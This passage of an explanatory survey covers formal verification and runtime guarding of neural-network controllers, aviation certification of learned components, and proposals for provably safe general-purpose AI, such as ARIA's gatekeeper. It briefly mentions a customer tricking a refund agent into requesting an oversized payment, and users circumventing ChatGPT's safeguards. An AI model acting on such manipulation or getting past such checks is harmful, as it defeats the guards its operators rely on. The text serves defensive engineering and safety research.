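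That choice can change whether a property holds. Three tools in the 2026 competition proved the property of a single pendulum, modelled as moving continuously while its network chose a new force 20 times a second. The same property fails if the pendulum is modelled as moving in steps of 0.05 seconds, and it also fails in immrax, where the network is modelled as reacting continuously. A reachability proof therefore assumes that the equations of motion, the timing and any limits on disturbances and sensor errors match the real machine. It also covers only the stated starting states and a limited time. The longest run that any tool proved safe for a benchmark's full set of starting states lasted 20 seconds.

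### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A *certificate* can cover runs of any length, because it requires a proof about only one step. For safety, the certificate is a *barrier function* B, a score like the one in VNN-COMP's safety certificates. It has to meet three conditions:

1. B(s) ≥ 0 for every starting state s.
2. B(s) < 0 for every unsafe state s.
3. If B(s) ≥ 0, then B(next s) ≥ 0.

B(s) ≥ 0 is then an invariant that no unsafe state satisfies. For a car that can brake at 5 m/s², is travelling at speed v and is d metres from an obstacle, one candidate is

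B = d − v²/10.

The second term is the stopping distance. Under full braking, both terms shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. A controller therefore satisfies the third condition if it always brakes fully before B can fall below zero.

A *Lyapunov function* V shows that a system settles at a target state x*, such as a quadcopter hovering in place. It must satisfy

V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(next x) < V(x) for every other x.

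For the car in its lane, V can be the distance from the centre, |x|, which halves at every step. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the change V(next x) − V(x) is a small ReLU network, and a verifier can check that it is negative. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this when the controller, the certificate and the equations of motion are all networks. The verifier treats them as one formula and splits the state space until its bounds can decide whether the condition holds in each part.

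Close to the target, V barely decreases, so the verifier needs a small tolerance or must exclude a small region around the target. A proof usually covers only a box of states, and a run could leave that box, so the guarantee applies only to starting states from which every run stays inside it.

For complicated systems, nobody may know a suitable formula for the certificate, so developers train a network to provide one, often together with the controller. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) first trains both on a mixture of states inside and outside the region from which the system currently seems to reach its target. Choosing states at random would give a poor mixture because the region can be small. For a pole balanced on a cart, the final region took up less than 1% of the space searched. The second stage uses the same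 kind of attack that finds adversarial examples to look for states in which V doesn't decrease, and adds them to the training data. When the attack finds no more, α,β-CROWN checks the result. A flaw in the training can't get a false certificate accepted, because the verifier must check every state in the region.

The regions were 5 to 150,000 times larger in volume than those from earlier methods. Volume can exaggerate such gains, because with six variables, a region seven times as wide in every direction has almost 118,000 times the volume. On the systems that could be verified, α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, an SMT solver that researchers often use for this task.

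The verified systems are still small. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's safety certificates cover nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and each network, which includes the controller and the equations of motion, has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of stability problems for a quadcopter that moves in two dimensions, with six state variables and 275 parameters. In these problems, a small ReLU network trained to imitate the equations of motion replaces them, so the proof applies to a real quadcopter only if the imitation is close enough.

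Like reachability, certificates depend on a correct model of the machine and its disturbances. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) separates the analysis of the machine's motion from the check on the network. It starts with a proof of which actions are safe in each state, written in a logic for systems that mix programs with continuous motion. A network verifier then only has to check that the network never outputs any other action. Applied to networks for vertical collision avoidance, the method found a case in which the network output an instruction to climb, followed by an unsafe instruction to descend.

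### A runtime monitor around an unverified network

If a network is too large to verify, engineers can add a *runtime monitor*, a simple component that checks the network's output while the system runs and can override it. In the *Simplex* design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a switch transfers control from a sophisticated, unverified controller to a simple one while the simple one can still prevent an accident. Engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the switch.

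*Shielding* leaves the network in control but removes its unsafe options. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor towards a wall. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by 1 or keep it the same, and then it moves as many squares as its new speed. At speed 3, braking takes it 2 squares, then 1, then 0, so it needs 3 free squares to stop. If it has 5 free squares, keeping its speed would leave it with 2, which is too few, so the shield permits only braking. With 6 free squares, the robot may also keep its speed, but not accelerate. For a finite model, a program can work out the permitted actions in advance. It removes every state in which no action is safe, then every state from which all actions could lead to a removed one, and so on until nothing changes.

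A guard for a car can use the stopping distance in the same way. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the guard checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. Before the next check, the network could at worst accelerate at 2 m/s². The car would then cover

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres

and reach a speed of 20.2 m/s. Braking from that speed at 5 m/s² takes

20.2² / (2 × 5) = 40.80 metres.

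The network may therefore keep control only while more than 42.8 metres remain. Otherwise, the guard brakes. At each check, the car has enough room either to drive for another 0.1 seconds under the network's control and then stop, or to stop if it brakes immediately, so it never hits the obstacle. The proof works for a network of any size, even one that gives random commands.

However, the proof depends on accurate values for distance, speed and braking. If the measured distance can be wrong by up to 3 metres, the limit rises from 42.8 to 45.8 metres. If the car is travelling at 21 m/s when the speedometer reads 20, it needs 4.2 metres more than the original limit. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 83.6 metres, and a guard that still used 42.8 metres could let it hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h.

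*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) tests a guard that checks the network's inputs instead of its outputs. The networks imitate large tables of advice for simplified versions of ACAS. After training, the developers run each network on every entry in its table and store the entries it gets wrong in a smaller table. During flight, the system looks in the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. In the best designs, the network got at least 97% of the entries right, and the network and smaller table together were nearly a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

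The combined system always agrees with the original table at its grid points, but real distances and angles usually fall between those points, where this check proves nothing. An earlier version used neural network verifiers to check whole regions between the points. The guard also reproduces any dangerous advice in the original table.

All these guards need a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, though this has its own risks on a motorway, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. As Bak and Tran note, no collision avoidance system can guarantee safety if the intruder is faster and deliberately pursues the aircraft. A guard also can't help if a pedestrian steps out 20 metres in front of a car that needs 40 metres to stop. If the limits are too cautious, the guard will brake so often that the car becomes impractical or gets hit from behind.

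### Cameras

The braking guard takes the distance to the obstacle as an input. Radar or a laser scanner can measure this distance fairly directly, but if it comes from a network that interprets camera images, the guard depends on another unverified network. If that network fails to detect the obstacle, the guard won't brake.

Reachability analysis and certificates both need a formula for what the controller receives in each state, but no formula turns an aircraft's position into the pixels its camera will record. The image also depends on the weather, the light, dirt on the lens and everything else in view.

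Some researchers train a second network, an image generator, to simulate the camera. Kaulen and colleagues describe a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The generator produces the controller's images from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Combined, the generator and the controller form one network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, which makes verification much easier. In another set of problems, a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four more numbers to vary the scene, and the verifier has to show that a separate network estimates the distance correctly from the picture.

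As with the slanted digits, these proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce. Two or four numbers can't describe everything that might appear on a taxiway, such as a puddle that reflects the sky. Checking the generator against real photographs gives only statistical evidence about the photographs someone has collected.

Another approach leaves the pictures out of the proof and assumes a limit on the camera network's error, such as 3 metres in the braking example. Engineers can estimate from test data how often the error stays within the limit. Even if it does so for 99.9% of pictures, a system that uses ten pictures a second will exceed the limit about 36 times an hour on average. Many of these errors may be harmless because no obstacle is near, but they may also come in clusters, for instance whenever the sun is low. A second sensor that works differently, such as radar, helps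 more than another camera, which the same sunlight could blind.

### Guards for software agents

A guard also works only if someone can state the hazard precisely, as in "less than 42.8 metres remain", which is easy to check. A hazard such as "the car is driving inconsiderately" is hard to check because it has no precise definition.

For software agents, the easiest hazards to state concern access, such as which files an agent may read or which payments it may make. Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, is designed for writing access rules. Each rule permits or forbids certain requests, and an authorization program checks every request before it is carried out. Cedar's developers used Lean to prove that their model of this program refuses a request unless a rule permits it, and that one matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules. The program that customers run is written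 in Rust. The developers haven't proved that it matches the Lean model, but they compare the two on large numbers of random inputs.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay refunds of up to 100 dollars. A customer who tricks the agent into requesting a refund of 5,000 dollars gets nothing, because the guard refuses the request whatever the agent's reasons. This works only if every payment goes through the guard, so the agent must not have the password to the payment system. The agent could still make 50 payments of 100 dollars each, unless the rules take account of earlier payments. Cedar can't prevent the agent from giving a customer false information about the terms of a refund, because no access rule describes that harm.

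## Getting a system with learned components approved

A proof or a guard helps an aircraft maker only if the certifying authority accepts it as evidence. The rules for ordinary software are well established, but authorities and standards bodies are still writing the rules for trained networks.

### Requirements, code and tests

Developers usually get aircraft software approved by following DO-178C, a standard that the American organisation RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure, from A (a crash) to D (a minor problem) and E (no effect). At the higher levels, developers have to trace every requirement to code and tests, and all code back to a requirement.

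Suppose a warning must sound whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer might write:

```
if height < 500 and gear_up:
    sound_warning()
```

Engineers derive tests from the requirement and then measure how much of the code the tests execute. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the result on its own, which takes three tests here: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. If the tests for all the requirements don't execute some line, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line does something nobody asked for.

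DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets proofs replace some reviews and tests. The developer has to justify that the method is sound and that its assumptions hold. Since a proof doesn't execute code, the developer must also show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing beyond what they call for. Airbus had replaced some tests of A380 software with proofs before the supplement appeared. Some tests on the real hardware remain necessary, because a proof relies on a model of the processor. In a talk on formal methods, Collins Aerospace (2019), which makes aircraft electronics, expected formal methods to eliminate some testing but not all of it.

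### Where a trained network doesn't fit

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that almost any input executes all the code that runs a network, so one test can achieve 100% coverage. Replacing every weight with a random number would make the network useless, but the coverage would still be 100%.

Tracing also fails, because a developer cannot point to a requirement that explains why a particular weight in an ACAS Xu network is 0.37 and not 0.38. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls the tracing objectives irrelevant for networks. Those objectives are meant to rule out unintended behaviour, and developers still need a way to show that training has introduced none.

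Cofer, who works at Collins, divides this question into three parts. *Generalisation* concerns new inputs that lie between the training examples. *Stability* concerns small changes to an input. *Robustness* concerns inputs near the edge of the conditions the network is meant for. Confusingly, the property that verification researchers call local robustness comes under stability here. Existing verifiers are best equipped to answer this part of the question.

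### New rules for aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its expectations in a series of concept papers. The second, from March 2024, covers networks that assist people or work alongside them. EASA released a draft of the third in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

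Under the papers, developers must provide *learning assurance*, evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the data and the training. For example, they must show that the data represent the intended operating conditions, and quantify how well the network will perform on new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA is exploring formal methods, runtime monitors and automatically generated tests as acceptable ways to meet its objectives. For now, EASA accepts only networks that learned from labelled examples before deployment, and none at levels A or B.

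Binding rules will take longer. EASA made its first formal proposal on 10 November 2025, according to its paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The paper's summary of what counts as evidence lists robustness testing but not formal methods. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still pending in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, for particular areas of aviation, is due to follow.

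Industry is writing its own standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the American body SAE International calls ARP6983. The first draft put to a ballot drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. The first issue will go no higher than level C and will exclude networks that keep learning in service. The outline presented in 2025 describes a process with objectives and doesn't mention formal methods.

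The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products instead. Collins proposed a small network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. The pilot makes the decision, so the network is at level D. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough: a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the data and training, and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention a proof as part of this evidence.

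The FAA also worries that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished network. That should favour proof, which applies to the finished network however it was developed. But most of what the FAA wants to know is statistical, such as the network's expected error and the confidence in its answers. Verifiers can contribute mainly to one item on its list, *sensitivity*, which is how much the output changes when the input does.

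Some researchers want to replace the tracing of individual requirements altogether. In a July 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply a method called Overarching Properties to a system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. The method requires an argument that the specified behaviour is what people want, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything extra in it causes no unacceptable harm. The third part addresses unintended behaviour directly, without requiring anyone to explain each weight. The report is research on a level A function, though, not an approval.

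### Cars, process plants and the AI Act

Outside aviation, some standards are more favourable to formal methods. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues) lists three documents that recommend formal methods for high-risk systems: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 5469 on AI and functional safety. The second part of ISO/IEC 24029 is entirely about how to use them. However, a recommendation is weaker than a requirement, and ISO/IEC 5469 is a technical report, a type of document that sets no requirements.

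IEC 61511 covers the safety systems of process plants, such as a valve that shuts automatically when the pressure gets too high. It doesn't address neural networks, so there is no agreement on what evidence a developer would need to provide to use one there. A plant can still use a network for everyday control and leave emergency shutdown to conventional equipment.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, but does not prescribe formal methods. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. In aviation, the Act's requirements take effect through EASA's rules.

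| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 (conventional aircraft software) | In use | Optional, can replace some tests |
| EASA concept papers | Second issue published, third in draft | Optional, under exploration |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Absent from the 2025 outline |
| ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469 | Published | Recommended for high-risk systems |
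| IEC 61511 (process plants) | In use | Absent for networks, which it doesn't consider |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties postponed | Not prescribed |

None of these documents requires a proof about a neural network.

### The ForMuLA trial

The main European trial of formal methods for this purpose is ForMuLA, a joint project that EASA and Collins completed in April 2023. The project studied a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) explains how the verification worked.

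One property was stability. If x is a set of sensor readings and f(x) the estimated life, then in outline

if every reading in x′ is within ε of the one in x, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ.

Another property was monotonicity, which means that the estimated life must not increase if the signs of wear get worse. Ladner and colleagues report that the readings shift by 5% to 20% in the versions of these problems that Collins contributed to VNN-COMP.

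Ideally, these properties would hold for every possible set of readings. That was too hard to prove directly, so Kirov and colleagues checked them around each point in the test data. They used abstract interpretation to look for a proof and simulations to search for a counterexample.

The proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of the test points. Kirov and colleagues did not show how well the local properties substitute for the global one, leaving that to later work. EASA considers the trial concrete evidence that formal methods can help check a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but adds that the tools need to handle larger networks. The trial was also fairly low-risk, because the network doesn't control anything in flight.

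Deciding which inputs a proof should cover is also difficult. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* points out that a counterexample that could never occur in flight is no use to an assessor. Engineers usually set the range of each input separately, which ignores the relationships between inputs. Suppose a network receives altitude and air pressure. In a standard atmosphere, pressure falls from 1,013 hectopascals at sea level to 264 hectopascals at 10,000 metres. Separate ranges would allow sea-level pressure at 10,000 metres.

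Liu, who also works at Collins, proposes using the *convex hull* of the recorded data, the smallest region that contains all the data points and every straight line between any two points in the region. At 5,000 metres, the true pressure is about 540. The hull allows only 540 to 640, while the separate ranges allow 264 to 1,013. Leading verifiers can handle such regions directly. But a hull can leave out a rare combination that nobody recorded, and the proof doesn't apply when that combination occurs.

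### A cooling tower at CERN

The particle physics laboratory CERN has a network that controls the fans of a cooling tower for its largest accelerator. It imitates a conventional controller that recalculates the best plan at every step, which takes much more computing. One requirement is that the network can make use of a certain range of fan speeds:

there is an input x for which v_min ≤ f(x) ≤ v_max.

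Verifiers normally prove claims about every input, so the engineers negated the question and asked whether f(x) lies outside the range for every x. A counterexample would be an input that produces one of the wanted speeds. A proof would mean that the network can never choose a speed in that range.

This property concerns a single run of the network, so it doesn't show that the water stays cool enough. Fink and colleagues find that no single method covers all of CERN's needs. General-purpose model checkers can express properties of the whole loop and can examine the code that will run, so they can catch mistakes made in translating the network into that code. But in CERN's experience they can't handle large or deep networks.

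Communication between specialists can be as much of an obstacle as the tools. A safety engineer might require that the temperature never exceed 60°C. A control engineer then has to turn this into limits for the controller, and a verification expert has to turn those limits into formulas. Each uses different terms, so they often need several rounds of discussion before the formulas match what the safety engineer meant.

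### Making sure the verified network is the one that runs

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small onboard processor. An assessor therefore has to know that the converted network still behaves like the one the developer verified. Many developers store networks in ONNX, a common file format that describes a network as a graph of operations, such as multiplying by a table of weights.

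If the description of an operation is ambiguous, two programs can get different results from the same file. Suppose an operation averages blocks of four pixels, and a block at the edge of the picture contains only two, both with the value 6. A program that divides by two gets 6, while one that treats the missing pixels as zeros and divides by four gets 3.

The Safe ONNX group, which includes Airbus and Thales, is defining a version of the format without such ambiguities. According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, the group specifies each operation twice, once mathematically and once in enough detail to program, and proves that the second specification refines the first. It does the same for whole graphs. The mathematical version of a graph lets independent operations run in any order, while the detailed version fixes one order that provably gives a correct result.

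The group can use these specifications to produce verified reference code, for instance in C. Manufacturers will probably still want faster code for their own processors. They can test its outputs against the reference, but this doesn't prove that the two always match.

### How much weight proof can carry

Sceptics can point out that approval has so far relied mostly on tests and narrow operating limits. The FAA accepted a plan based on test results for the cruising-altitude network, and the pilot decides whether to follow the network's suggestions, which limits the harm a bad one can do. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues support formal methods but object that most research verifies simple networks unlike those in real use, in isolation from the systems around them. Newcomb and Ochoa likewise found little validation of formal methods under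 real conditions.

For very small networks, testing can amount to a proof because it can cover every possible input. For some simple functions, Cofer suggests rounding each input to one of a fixed set of values. With five inputs and 100 values for each, there are 10^10 combinations, and a computer running a million tests per second could check them all in under three hours. With 100 inputs, there would be 10^200 combinations, which is far too many to test.

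Tests alone are an impractical way to show that the most dangerous failures, those associated with level A, are rare enough. Aviation rules require a failure that would crash an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from tests alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or over 340 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft. For the serious but less dangerous failures associated with level C, the limit is about one in 100,000 hours, and 300,000 hours of testing without a failure would be enough. DO-178C deliberately assigns no failure rates to software, but the comparison suggests why statistical evidence is easier to accept at level C than at level A.

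Verifiers also find important faults. Cofer reports that Collins used Marabou to analyse a Boeing network for avoiding other aircraft. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, which was unintended.

Cofer would therefore allow simple networks even at level A if the developer can rule out unintended behaviour, whether by formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. A network counts as simple if its inputs are a few well-defined sensor values with known limits, which excludes images. The division seems sensible, although Collins has a commercial interest in getting such networks approved. It would allow networks like those for ACAS Xu and limit camera networks to roles where a failure does little harm.

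An assessor who accepts a proof in place of tests must trust the verifier that produced it, but most of the tools in VNN-COMP 2026 gave at least one incorrect result. Under DO-178C, developers have to qualify a tool that replaces a required check if nobody verifies its output. If the verifier produced a proof certificate with each result, the developer could qualify a small proof checker instead of the large, fast-changing verifier.

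## Proposals for guarantees about general-purpose AI

The networks that Cofer would allow at level A have one narrow task and a few well-defined inputs. A general-purpose AI system, such as a language model that writes code, answers medical questions and operates other software, has neither. Some researchers still want the developers of powerful AI to guarantee its safety, not just show that it passed tests.

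Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the best-known proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. They hope for progress like that in bridge building, where about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

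### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The scheme has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* either proves that the AI, or an action it proposes, meets the specification in the model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

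Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part of a guarantee. A world model can be a black-box simulator trained on data, a causal model that experts have fully checked, or, most ambitiously, a model proved to agree with the laws of physics. A specification can cover anything from one limited hazard to everything that people want. Verification ranges from informal tests to proofs short enough for people to read. The weakest part limits the guarantee, since a perfect proof about an inaccurate simulator doesn't prevent harm in the real world.

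The verifier can check each proposed action before anyone carries it out, so nobody has to prove anything about the AI's billions of weights. The world model becomes the difficult part. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may often be an improvement, because a world model can be much simpler than the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

### A power grid as an example

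According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, the UK's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand, and operators keep extra fossil fuel plants ready because they don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout. AI could help them plan with smaller margins. But University of Oxford's *Sageflex safeguarded AI agents for grid edge flexibility* reports that a lack of safety guarantees keeps operators from adopting one promising method.

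Suppose an AI proposes settings for the next half hour. In the world model, demand D will be between 29 and 31 gigawatts, wind power W will be between 8 and 10, and at most one power station will fail, which removes up to 1.2. The AI chooses the output G of the other power stations and a reserve R that can start in time. The specification requires enough power in every case the model allows:

W + G + R − loss ≥ D.

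The worst case combines low wind, high demand and a failure, so the verifier has to check that

8 + G + R − 1.2 ≥ 31, or G + R ≥ 24.2.

If the AI proposes G = 21 and R = 3, the verifier rejects the plan and returns the worst case, in which supply falls 0.2 gigawatts short, as a counterexample. With R = 3.3 the plan passes. A second check covers high wind and low demand, when the power stations must be able to cut output by 2 gigawatts. A real grid also has limits on every line and needs a far larger model, but the same principle applies.

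The model allows any demand within the range, rather than predicting when people will switch on their kettles. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach, called *nondeterminism*, for modelling people in general. It works well here because the reserve is enough for any demand in that range, but it works badly for a chatbot, because if the model lets a reader do anything with an answer, almost no answer counts as safe.

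The proof is also only as good as the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each of n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the specification holds throughout with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

Over the 17,520 half-hours in a year, the guarantee is 98.3% if ε is one in a million, but 17% if ε is one in 10,000. No proof supplies ε, so someone has to estimate it from past events, which include few of the rarest kind. In August 2019, lightning struck a power line in England, and a wind farm and a gas power station failed almost together. The operator had enough reserve for the largest single failure, but more than a million customers lost power. A proof based on the model above would not have covered this event.

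Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a runtime monitor that compares the world with the model and hands control to a trustworthy backup if the two differ. A monitor can detect demand drifting out of its range, but it has little time to act when two power stations fail within a second.

### Proofs built into software and hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to controllable AI of human-level ability or above. They reason that however intelligent an AI becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do anything provably impossible. Checking a proof also takes little computation, so people can use an AI's work without trusting the AI.

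They build on *proof-carrying code*, George Necula's idea from the 1990s, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Computer chips would not run a program without a valid proof. DNA synthesisers would not make a sequence, and drones would not fly, without a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful programs in the world they envision would not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Networks would discover knowledge and algorithms, and AI would then turn these into ordinary code with proofs. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark conjectured that as networks get smarter, people will be able to extract a larger share of what the networks know.

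Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used testing library Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Hatfield-Dodds concludes that people will keep using networks for those tasks and will still have to deal with the risks. Nobody knows how to write a conventional program that converses as well as a language model, which supports this argument.

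### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a publicly funded UK research agency. Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in mid-2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes the original aim of building a "gatekeeper" that checks what an AI proposes and demonstrating it convincingly in at least one area, such as balancing a power grid.

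In November 2025 the programme cancelled its plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI models to use its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team to the tools.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as power grids and made cybersecurity the main application of its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the speed of AI progress as the reason. ARIA had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general chat service, but companies had already made high-risk AI openly available.

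Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with verified software for critical systems.

ARIA is still developing mathematical languages that can describe software, physical machines and uncertainty together. It is also developing a database in which many AI agents can build proofs in parallel, and ways for people to review specifications. The physical projects from the first round can finish. In one of them, researchers have interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and have built mathematical models of the processes. The programme ends in late 2027.

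These changes are sensible, but verified firewalls and cryptography don't answer the original question of whether a gatekeeper can control a general-purpose AI. In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quoted Dalrymple as saying that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, and that the next best thing was to limit the damage.

### The case against

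Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. The Perseverance rover's landing software had a formal guarantee against certain internal errors, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. Dickson puts the historical failure rate of Mars missions at about 50%, with software responsible for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

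Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require its starting state, and when Google researchers mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

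Harm is also difficult to define. A rule against false images would miss an authentic photograph that misleads people because of a false caption. A commenter under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* notes that even in pure software, proving that a program does what its owner wants is different from proving that it never harms anyone else's system. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database on the other side of the world, so the proof would have to describe that database, including the bug.

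Finally, the machine in use might differ from the one the proof describes. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser can check the theorem but can't easily check that every circuit in the delivered machine matches the theorem's description. The user of a chatbot on a distant server can check even less. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that companies and countries that don't trust each other could rely on shared proofs, but Dickson expects this to require intrusive and continuous inspections. Ammann's plan acknowledges that this problem is unsolved.

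### The replies

In the discussion under Dickson's post, Omohundro replied that engineers should design systems to be verifiable rather than try to verify whatever already exists, just as programmers can avoid code whose termination nobody can prove. Omohundro added that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter. This is of limited help, because knowing the equations doesn't make it feasible to solve them for 36 trillion cells.

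Another commenter complained that Dickson had attacked an impossible version of the DNA proposal, since a machine that provably refuses every sequence on a fixed list of pathogens needs no simulation of the body. This is right, and such a machine would be useful, but it would not recognise a new pathogen. Dickson's objection still holds against the stronger guarantees that both papers ask for in places. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that new designs are safe for humans, and Dalrymple and colleagues want a limit on the risk from any given sequence.

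Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, then accurate enough models of the world must be possible. But a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan, which takes a much better model than an attacker needs to find one that works. The AI's own model may also be encoded in weights that nobody can interpret.

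Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least means writing them down, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't make the result a guarantee about the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

The older objection that proofs take too much labour is now weaker. In 2024 Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI would prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026. A small team has since completed the Signal proof in four weeks rather than years. Tegmark reports that AI's success rate at verifying existing programs rose from 68% to 96% in one year.

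This progress is consistent with Dickson's view that AI would help with proving, but that modelling and specification were the real obstacles. The Signal team had a published protocol, a precise model of the processor and a standard model of an attacker, but no one has anything similar for a conversation between a chatbot and an unhappy teenager.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Other researchers try to prove properties of the network itself, starting from an explanation of how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 parameters.

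There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can test them all. The networks were right on 99.92% of them on average. Testing every input is a valid proof of their accuracy, but a long one, and it would become infeasible for longer inputs.

Gross and colleagues studied the weights and found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the one that gets the most. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets roughly 12 times as much as 48.

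A shorter proof can use the fact that attention calculates a weighted average. Roughly, if the network is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on mixtures of them. For the input [7, 50, 22, 31], the simple inputs include [7, 50, 7, 31] and [22, 50, 22, 31]. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs treat all sufficiently small numbers alike and assume the worst case for them.

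| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on errors | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the proved accuracy falls because the shorter proofs have to count every undecided input as a mistake. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof and found that more faithful explanations gave better bounds, so a proof can also test how good an explanation is.

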